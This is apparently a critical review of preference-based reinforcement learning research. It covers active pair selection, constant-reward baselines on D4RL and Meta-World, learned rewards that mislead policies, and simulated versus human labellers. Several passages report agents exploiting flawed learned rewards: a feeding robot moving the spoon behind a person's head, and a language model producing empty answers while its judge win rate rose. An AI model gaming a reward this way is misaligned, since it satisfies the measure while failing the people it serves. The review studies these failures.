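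| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

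Ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks in Shin and colleagues' table, although they conclude that it did so on all five. The exception was traffic merging, where random choice scored 110.1 and disagreement 89.0. They acknowledge earlier in the paper that random choice did best on that task.

Each score is an average of only three runs, and the table has no error bars. The appendix also lists interquartile means for most tasks, which makes it possible to recover some of the missing detail. For three runs, Shin and colleagues compute the interquartile mean by giving the middle run a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.25 each, then dividing by 1.5. It follows that

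$$\text{middle run} = 2 \times \text{interquartile mean} - \text{mean}$$

On the medium maze, the interquartile means are 90.6 for random choice and 91.4 for disagreement. The middle run therefore scored about 110 for random choice and 96 for disagreement, so random choice did better by that measure. Random choice had a lower average because one of its three runs scored below zero, which is worse than a random policy. On the small maze, the middle runs scored almost the same, 101 for random choice and 99 for disagreement, and one poor run again lowered the average for random choice.

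This calculation assumes that both averages cover the same runs. It gives a negative score for one kitchen result, which seems impossible, so the two tables may not match exactly. If the maze figures are right, choosing comparisons by disagreement may have prevented an occasional failure, but one failure in three runs is weak evidence.

The result also depended on the RL algorithm. The main table uses AWR. With CQL, choosing comparisons by disagreement scored lower than random choice on both mazes, with 54.8 against 87.0 on the small one and 33.1 against 41.1 on the medium one.

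Shin and colleagues' full results are more favourable to ensemble disagreement, which scored higher than random choice on 14 of 16 datasets. If the two were equally good, a lead on at least 14 would happen about once in 480 times. But disagreement was the most successful of four rules, some of its leads were below one point, and on many of the extra datasets even a constant reward gives good results. The results make a small general advantage plausible but do not establish its size.

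The effect on the reward models was more consistent. After ten rounds, Shin and colleagues measured preference accuracy on pairs the models had not seen. Accuracy was higher with ensemble disagreement than with random choice on all six tasks they checked. On HalfCheetah it rose from 87.3% with random choice to 94.2% with disagreement, which cuts the errors by more than half. On traffic merging it rose from 84.1% to 88.1%, yet the resulting policy was worse. Active selection can therefore improve the reward model, as intended, without improving the agent.

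### Random choice with language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on language models. It used online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training and a judge, in this case another AI model and not a person, labels pairs of them.

The trained models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. The judges were three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. Both selection methods had the same labelling and training budgets, and each average covers three runs.

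Their active method first picks the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the model gave a low average probability to the answers it generated. For those prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This second step is nearly the opposite of PEBBLE's rule, because it favours pairs on which the model already has a strong preference. The label either confirms that preference or gives the model a large correction.

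The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts for which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before DPO training. The detailed results contain 27 comparisons between random and active selection:

| Training data | Comparisons | Random choice ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | 9 | 6 | 3 |

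Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings negligible improvements over random choice. In Welch's t-tests on their printed averages and standard deviations, random choice is significantly better at the 5% level in at least seven comparisons, and active selection is significantly better in none. The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B trained for harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, where the win rate was 85% with random choice and 66% with active selection.

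Three runs can still be too few to detect a modest gain. With Skywork judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached 60.9% with random choice and 61.5% with active selection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +7 percentage points.

Active selection was also much slower, taking 181 seconds for one full cycle of generating answers, selecting pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The paper's figure of a roughly 20-fold increase comes from these times, so it covers the whole cycle and not just the selection step. The extra three minutes are hard to justify when an AI judge supplies the labels almost for free, but they would matter much less if an expert had to read two long technical answers for each label.

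### Fewer collapses, perhaps

Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit. They also tested each trained model on seven standard benchmarks, because a model can learn to score better with the judge while losing its general abilities. In one example, Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge gave shorter and shorter answers until all were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from random pairs, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point in both cases. The standard deviations for random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so most of each loss probably came from a single run that collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable for models prone to collapse.

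Their other results make this less convincing. When Gemma-2B learned general instructions with Skywork as the judge, accuracy fell by more than 9 points under both methods. When Llama-3.2-3B learned them with DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random choice. Across all 27 comparisons, accuracy fell by about 9 points or more six times with random choice and three times with active selection. If each of these losses reflects one collapsed run, that is 6 of 81 runs against 3 of 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

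With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, active selection preserved benchmark accuracy slightly better than random selection on all three models tested, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. But its win rates were lower on all three.

These experiments cover only one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues did not test ensemble disagreement, or methods that aim for variety among the selected pairs. They also compared the methods at a fixed labelling budget, so they could have missed an advantage with far fewer labels. Their result is good evidence against using this method by default for small models, but not against active selection for language models in general.

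### When selection seems to help

Active selection needs a large pool with real differences between the pairs. Shin and colleagues asked six people to label 100 random pairs each on the medium maze, then used each selection rule to choose 15 of a person's 100 labels. Random choice averaged 119.8 on the true reward and ensemble disagreement 117.3. When all 600 labels were pooled, the averages were 122.5 and 122.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that selection matters more as the pool grows, which would fit the better results of active selection on their full datasets. The difference between these two small tests is too small to confirm that explanation.

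Choosing pairs by uncertainty also works best when the reward model has had enough training for its uncertainty to be useful, but not so much that further labels hardly matter. In HalfCheetah experiments, Shin and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement had the largest advantage over random choice when training started with 50 random pairs, and a smaller one with 25 or 100. They argue that 25 pairs were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active selection. A similar effect might explain why uncertainty rules helped PEBBLE on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah, although no one has tested this directly.

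The results also depend on how the program estimates uncertainty. With AWR, dropout disagreement beat random choice on only 4 of Shin and colleagues' 16 datasets, compared with 14 for ensemble disagreement. But with CQL, dropout disagreement did far better than ensemble disagreement on the small maze, scoring 102.3 against 54.8. A rule that works with one RL algorithm may therefore not work with another.

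The case for active selection is strongest when labels are expensive, the task is hard and there are many varied pairs to choose from. It is weakest in online training with a cheap judge, where a random draw already shows the model's current behaviour. QPA suggests that a random draw from recent behaviour is a harder baseline to beat than one from a long history. PEBBLE's favourable results on Quadruped used the longer history, so they don't show whether selecting by uncertainty would still beat random choice if both were limited to recent behaviour.

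## Tests of whether the learned reward matters

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better agent, as the traffic-merging results showed. On some benchmarks, an agent can also do well when its reward contains no information about the task, so a high score there isn't evidence that a method learned anything from preferences. Researchers can check whether a benchmark has this problem by replacing the reward with zeros, another constant or random numbers and training the agent again.

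### Replacing the reward with a constant

Shin and colleagues ran this check on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. They trained agents on each dataset's true reward, on a reward of zero at every step, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They measured the loss from having no real reward as

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\{J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\ 0\}}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})} \times 100\%$$

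where each $J$ is a return under the true reward and $J_{\text{random}}$ belongs to a policy that picks its actions at random.

On HalfCheetah-medium, a dataset from a partly trained running robot, the agent earned 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with the constant reward. A random policy earned −286, so the agent lost 112 of the 4,382 points between the random policy and the true reward, a degradation of 2.5%. On Maze2D-umaze, a small maze, the return fell from 104.4 to 56.5, a degradation of 87%, since the random policy earned 49.5.

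At a 20% threshold, only five datasets were suitable for testing learned rewards: two mazes, traffic merging, HalfCheetah-random and one of three kitchen datasets. The constant reward did better than the true reward on four of the five Hopper datasets, which come from a one-legged hopping robot.

The table scores the constant reward on the 0-to-100 scale Shin and colleagues used for learned rewards, where 100 matches the true reward. The learned rewards are those trained on pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement.

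| Dataset | Return with true reward | Return with constant reward | Constant reward, rescaled | Learned reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | −16 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 104 | 94 |
| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 108 | 93 |

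The learned reward's score of 103 on HalfCheetah-medium is weak evidence of success because a constant reward scores 97 there. On the two Hopper datasets, the learned reward did worse than the constant. On the mazes, nearly all of the score depends on the reward. HalfCheetah-random only just qualified, with a degradation of 19.98% calculated from its printed returns. A constant reward scores 80 on that dataset.

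These results have several weaknesses. Each return is an average of three runs with no error bars, so a dataset near the threshold could easily fall on the other side if the runs were repeated. Shin and colleagues tested four offline algorithms but tabulated results for only one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR). They also rounded the kitchen scores to one decimal. Kitchen-complete and Kitchen-partial have identical printed scores, yet the listed degradation is 25% for the first and 0% for the second. For Kitchen-mixed, the constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, which should give a degradation of zero, but the table lists 16.7%.

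Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on the expert datasets. But with the true reward, AWR earned only 468 on HalfCheetah-expert, about a ninth of what it earned on the medium data. The low degradation there may mean that AWR learned badly from any reward.

If a constant reward does as well as the true reward, even a perfect reward model can't stand out, so a method's score isn't evidence for or against its reward model. If the constant does much worse, a good score shows that the learned reward contains useful information, but not that a small lead over another method is real.

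### How a wrong reward can produce good behaviour

AWR trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better results than expected. The weight on an action is

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return expected from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every weight is 1. AWR then simply imitates the data, a method known as behavioural cloning. If the data come from a competent agent, so does the resulting behaviour.

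Unlike a reward of zero, a positive constant gives longer recordings a higher return when some recordings end early, for example because the robot fell, and AWR copies the longer ones more. On Hopper-random, the lengths of the recordings contained information about hopping, which may explain why the agent earned 130 with the constant, compared with 29 with zeros and 123 with the true reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general explanation. Offline algorithms can't try out new actions, so many of them are pessimistic and assume that anything outside the data will turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

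$$\max_\pi\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the reward $\tilde r$ in the data, whether or not that reward is correct. The cost $c$ is 1 for state-action pairs that are not in the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint keeps the agent to pairs that are in the data. If all the policies that satisfy the constraint are good, the choice of reward hardly matters.

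In a small grid world, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings ended at the key. Agents trained with a pessimistic algorithm, which treated early endings as the worst outcome, reached the key with a zero reward, a random reward and the negative of the true reward. Behavioural cloning failed on the same data.

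Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms and the same three wrong rewards, using ten seeds per setting. On Hopper and Walker2d data where longer recordings had higher returns, the two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally did well with wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true one. Other algorithms were less robust, and CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on every Walker2d dataset.

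The effect was weaker on datasets that mixed many policies of different quality, because an agent could stay within the data and still perform either well or badly. All HalfCheetah recordings have the same length, and wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. Imitation therefore probably explains the small degradation that Shin and colleagues found on HalfCheetah-medium, whereas recording length probably helped on Hopper.

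Li and colleagues' data preparation may have exaggerated the effect. Before training with wrong rewards, they removed the final steps of recordings that ended in failure from the Hopper and Walker2d data. This probably meant that falling took the agent outside the data, which pessimistic algorithms avoid.

They recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and they propose a score for how much a dataset helps:

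$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\ 0\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the returns after training on zero, random and negated rewards. If $\hat J^*$ is 100, the score is 10 when the worst of those three returns is 90, and 1.25 when it is 20. The score depends on the algorithm as well as the data, so a score published for one algorithm can't substitute for testing another.

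### Constant rewards when the agent can act

Constant rewards can also work online, where pessimism about a fixed dataset is not a factor. Shin and colleagues cite *DERAIL* for the finding that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In that paper, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) argue that complex benchmarks are slow and can't isolate failures. They built simple tasks that each test one ability, and used them to find design flaws in a popular implementation of preference-based learning.

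The cause is again the length of an episode. A constant reward $c$ over $T$ steps has the discounted return

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With a constant reward of $c = 1$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an agent that falls over after 100 steps earns a return of 63, and one that lasts 1,000 steps earns almost 100. The agent therefore learns to stay upright. With $c = -1$ it learns to end the episode quickly, which helps if the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. If all episodes have the same length, every policy earns the same return, so the agent learns nothing from the reward.

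The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, but it can affect what an agent learns to do in tasks that can end early. For example, subtracting 2 from every score can turn a reward for staying alive into a reward for ending early. In these tasks, a method could therefore gain from how it rescales its rewards rather than from what it learned.

Designers can remove this shortcut by fixing the length of episodes. The benchmarks for *imitation* (2022), a software library for reward and imitation learning, use versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker that continue after the robot falls. The standard versions of HalfCheetah and Swimmer already never end early. Fixed lengths don't remove the problem of imitation in offline datasets, as HalfCheetah-medium shows.

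### What recent offline papers do about it

Some later papers changed their datasets because of these findings. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier offline PbRL papers relied mainly on D4RL, where policies trained with wrong rewards can score highly. It introduces new robot-arm datasets and LiRE, a method that ranks clips in lists. The table shows its reported success rates, averaged over eight tasks, with 500 labels and six runs per method.

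| Reward or method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| True reward | 86% |
| LiRE | 75% |
| OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues | 43% |
| Preference Transformer | 41% |
| Plain reward model | 40% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 24% |
| DPPO | 15% |

On these datasets, each of four published methods was either barely better than a plain reward model or much worse. The results suggest that gains on D4RL are weak evidence of how well a method works on tasks where the reward matters, though they come from a paper promoting its own method. The table has no constant-reward row, but the 46-point gap between the true reward and the plain reward model shows that a poor reward usually hurts performance on these tasks.

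Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, chose the same datasets because agents can't learn from them with random or constant rewards. They rely on that property rather than testing wrong rewards in their main results, even though their method uses a different offline algorithm.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* avoids the D4RL locomotion data, citing the survival instinct. Its main tests use data from agents that explored without any reward, which should make imitation much less useful. The main tables have no constant-reward baseline, but a similar ablation on two tasks set the weight of the preference loss to zero during fine-tuning. This lowered performance, so the preferences did matter there.

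Among these papers, only *OPRIDE* reports scores for wrong rewards alongside its own scores, on seven Meta-World tasks. Most of the data for these tasks came from a scripted policy that often took random actions, and only 5% came from the script with milder noise. The table also includes the paper's scores for three earlier methods. All the preference-based methods had ten labels.

| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
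|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE clearly beat the zero reward on Coffee-push, Push-wall and Sweep, so its learned reward was useful there. On Push, the zero reward did nearly as well as OPRIDE, so OPRIDE's 48-point lead over OPRL comes mostly from the harm OPRL's reward did. Both OPRL and Preference Transformer did worse than the zero reward on six of the seven tasks. On Soccer, a negated reward scored 44.0, almost the same as OPRIDE.

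In a separate experiment on Push, OPRIDE's score rose from 50.9 with ten labels to 76.8 with 20 and 84.0 with 100. So preferences seem to have helped on this task, but only with more than ten labels.

The zero-reward scores need checking. All these methods used the offline algorithm IQL, which weights recorded actions much as AWR does. With a zero reward, it should therefore reduce to behavioural cloning. Yet on Push, the paper reports a score of 1.2 for behavioural cloning and 57.5 for the zero reward. Some difference in the set-ups must explain this gap.

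*OPRIDE* also reports results on six D4RL locomotion datasets but gives no wrong-reward scores for them. Shin and colleagues had already tested four of the six and found all four unsuitable for testing reward learning. On HalfCheetah-medium, OPRIDE and the three methods it is compared with score between 41.5 and 42.4, as one would expect if the reward hardly matters.

### Accurate reward models that lead to bad behaviour

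In the opposite failure, a reward model predicts preferences very well, but a policy trained on it performs badly. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce good and bad behaviour, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward, with three seeds each.

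| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the policies trained on the learned reward earned much more of it than the successful policies did. The cause was therefore the reward model, which scored the worse behaviour higher, and not poor policy training. Three seeds are few, but drops from 83% to 10% and from 97% to 1% are far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

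The errors came from correlations that held in the training data but not in general. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions went with better feeding. The reward model learned to give more reward as that difference shrank, even below zero, when it should have given the most reward at a distance of zero. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. On the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast.

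Test accuracy did not reveal these errors because the test pairs came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs. Optimising the learned reward then led the policy to behaviour outside that range. Some irrelevant inputs made this easier. The true reward for reaching depends on the distance to the target and the size of the actions, not directly on joint angles or speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs, performance improved greatly, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose only slightly. In some of their other experiments, higher accuracy went with worse performance.

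The data are also less varied than the number of labels suggests. The 52,326 labels may come from only 324 trajectories, which can form exactly that many different pairs. More comparisons of the same trajectories would not show what happens when the spoon goes behind the head.

More precise labels do not guarantee that a learned reward will be accurate in a changed environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on the exact true reward at each step of an expert's behaviour, rather than on comparisons. In a small grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the kind of behaviour it was trained on but gave very different values in a changed version of the environment, where it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

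Tien and colleagues picked tasks on which they had seen this failure, so their results don't show how common it is. They also trained each reward model once on a fixed set of pairs. Online PbRL methods collect new labels as the agent's behaviour changes, so a labeller would eventually see the spoon behind the head and could correct the mistake. The study does establish that higher preference accuracy alone is not enough evidence of better behaviour. Preference accuracy is also a common measure for the reward models of language models.

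### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Online methods usually report the performance of the agent that trained alongside the reward model. That agent may do well because the reward model kept correcting it at the right moments, even if the final reward would mislead an agent starting from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing each finished reward model, training a new agent on it and scoring that agent with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) had run the same test on Atari games, but only as a short part of their paper.

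McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah with a simulated labeller and randomly chosen pairs. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then five new agents on each model.

With more training, the original agents earned higher returns, but the new agents earned lower ones. A method could therefore look better in the usual comparison while producing a worse reward function.

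Longer training may make a reward model less useful to a new agent because the clips used for labelling become less varied. In an example with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed fast running, while with 1 million steps they covered the whole range from bad to good. A reward model trained almost entirely on good running may give little guidance to an agent that can't yet run. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find a significant effect of longer training in their small grid worlds.

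A second experiment tested reward models that combine several networks. In a grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left it, so the data contained little about the outer room, and a single network sometimes gave high scores to places there. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost nothing. When the scores of five networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original one, apparently because the networks' errors partly cancelled out. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

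Both experiments used simple true rewards. The 50 new agents in each HalfCheetah setting share ten reward models, so they are not 50 independent tests. McKinney and colleagues also warn that the remedies may not work on larger problems. By contrast, new policies trained reliably on PBRR's repaired rewards.

How much a failure counts against a method depends on what its paper claims. If users need only the trained agent, they can discard the reward model, and a claim that 500 labels were enough to train that agent still holds. The failure matters if the paper claims that the method learned what the labeller wants, or if users plan to train a larger network, switch to a new RL algorithm or retrain after a change to the robot. With a frozen reward model, the test requires more training runs but no more labels, so even studies with human labellers could run it.

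## Simulated labellers compared with people

A simulated labeller answered the queries in most of the experiments described so far. Lee and colleagues used one in B-Pref because testing algorithms with people is slow and because researchers can't observe a person's reward function, so they can't score the agent against it.

The drawback of simulated labellers is that the same reward function generates the preference labels and scores the agent. A method that recovers this function perfectly therefore gets the highest score, even if people would have preferred different behaviour. An agent trained on human labels scores lower wherever the labellers disagree with the function, including where they are right.

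### B-Pref's six labellers

All six labellers apply the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward $r$, but replace each clip's total reward with $\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in the clip, $\beta$ sets how consistently the labeller picks the better clip, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to early steps.

| Labeller | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
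| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Random noise | Chooses by chance, with better odds for the better clip | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistakes | Answers like the oracle, then reverses some answers | 10% reversed |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two poor clips | Both earn less than 10% of the agent's current average for a clip |
| Ties | Calls close pairs equal | They differ by less than the same 10% |
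| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

Of the two labellers that give random wrong answers, the noisy one picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals are one point apart and 99% of the time when they are five points apart, whereas the mistake-making one errs equally often on every pair. The short-sighted labeller puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

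PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with the noisy labeller and the one that makes mistakes, but both performed well with labellers that skipped pairs or declared ties. On Quadruped-walk, skipping and ties led to better agents than the oracle's answers did, so forcing a choice on every pair can be harmful. Lee and colleagues also softened the labels, training towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but this hardly helped in five runs of PEBBLE on Walker-walk with 10% mistakes.

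Lee and colleagues acknowledged that none of these labellers might match a real person. Papers that reuse the labellers don't always describe them the same way. In the REED paper, for example, Metcalf and colleagues describe the skipping labeller as dropping a random 10% of pairs, rather than the pairs in which both clips are poor.

### A crowd labels three walker tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested the oracle most directly, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained the simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using SAC with a REED reward model. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and learned from 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

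Fifty people judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They could prefer either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The team collected labels for 200 pairs per round to be sure of having 100 usable ones. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The table shows normalised returns averaged over ten seeds.

| Part of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
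|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All of training | People | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Human labels and the oracle's labels gave nearly the same results until the last round, after which the agents trained on the oracle's labels did better on all three tasks. The gap was by far the largest on the stand task, where the agents trained on human labels stopped improving.

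In the first round, people's labels led to higher returns than the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues had people and the oracle label identical pairs, then trained agents for 20,000 steps on each set of labels. The returns were 0.66 with people's labels and 0.54 with the oracle's on stand, 0.87 and 0.69 on walk, and 1.01 and 0.96 on run. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the difference to ties. The early clips showed mostly aimless movement, and people often labelled them equal, while the oracle always chose one. This fits B-Pref's result on Quadruped-walk.

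The paper prints a spread beside each return in the table above, but these spreads can't be used as error bars when comparing the labellers. For the oracle on the stand task, they are 0.19 before step 190,000, 0.03 after it and 0.21 for all of training. If they measured variation between runs, the figure for all of training could be at most the weighted average of the other two, $0.38 \times 0.19 + 0.62 \times 0.03 = 0.09$. Also counting the change in return as the agent learns gives the printed 0.21. The first-round returns have no printed spread.

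The ten seeds also seem to share one set of human labels. One set for three tasks requires $3 \times 10 \times 200 \times 50 = 300{,}000$ answers, which is close to the number that people gave. The runs therefore probably differ only in which 100 of the 200 pairs they used, so the results give little evidence of how much the outcome would change with new clips and new people.

### Why people's labels did worse at the end

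Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that people find it harder to compare two clips once both look close to the target behaviour, while the oracle can still detect tiny differences in reward. One of their observations supports this. The agent that people trained to walk ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once.

But people agreed with one another more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the comparisons had become too hard, agreement should have fallen. People may instead have agreed on something that the reward function doesn't measure, which would have lowered their scores.

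The timing allows another explanation. Until step 190,000, new labels could correct the reward model's mistakes every 20,000 steps. The agent then trained for 310,000 steps on a fixed reward, which gave it time to exploit any remaining errors. The reward models trained on people's labels may have contained more of these errors all along.

The share of matching labels was a poor guide to performance. In the first round, people and the oracle gave the same label on 71% of pairs for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run, yet the resulting returns were closest on run. Keeping only the 100 pairs on which people agreed most didn't reliably improve returns. Compared with 100 random pairs, it lowered the return from 0.66 to 0.55 on stand and from 0.87 to 0.56 on walk, but raised it from 1.01 to 1.08 on run.

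Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labellers are justified for developing and comparing methods, although they warn that results may not carry over after the last round of labels. The first claim goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one learning method, on three tasks with the same robot body. Rankings based on the oracle would still hold if human labels lowered every method's return by the same proportion, but they could change if some methods depend more than others on exact answers to close pairs. An experiment with one method can't detect such a difference. A majority vote of 50 people is also more reliable than the single answer that most projects could afford.

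### A reward that its own designer often disagreed with

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. Their hand-written reward favours speed along a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. The reward's designer also compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights by eye.

| | Person preferred first flight | Person preferred second flight | Person called a tie |
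|---|---|---|---|
| Reward preferred first flight | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward preferred second flight | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Guessing with the same overall preferences would give about 50% agreement. The 39% disagreement rate is roughly four times the error rate of B-Pref's mistake-making labeller.

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward, which can't capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. Some of it may come from the annotator, since the study had only one and doesn't report how often that person would give the same answer twice. The program also chose many of the pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them, so the annotator and the reward might well agree more often on random pairs.

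The low agreement limits what the study's main result shows. Merk and colleagues introduce REC, a version of Preference PPO that tracks the reward model's uncertainty. With simulated labels, REC reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward, while plain Preference PPO reached 55.2%. These percentages measure how well each method recovered a reward that its designer disagreed with on two pairs in five, so they don't show which drone the designer would have preferred to watch. REC's lead of 144 points is also only 1.4 standard errors, given three runs of each method and standard deviations of 81 and 158 points.

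The version of REC trained on the annotator's labels flew the loops on a real drone, and the team taught it a vertical figure-of-eight without writing any reward. This is good evidence that learning from a person works. But the team didn't train plain Preference PPO on human labels, so the experiment can't show that REC is better than Preference PPO when a person does the labelling.

### Errors that follow a pattern

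Several methods try to detect and correct wrong labels, and researchers usually test them by reversing labels at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed 10% to 40% of the oracle's labels in more systematic ways. One kind of noise affects pairs of clips in which the robot's joint torques differ greatly, on the theory that violent movement confuses people. Another affects pairs that the reward model scores nearly equally.

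The table shows average returns over five runs with 30% of labels reversed. It compares RIME, which treats labels as suspect when they contradict its reward model's predictions, with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which do not filter labels.

| Task | Reversed labels | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | Random pairs | 363 | 535 | 406 | 93 |
| Walker-walk | Different torques | 625 | 209 | 379 | 228 |
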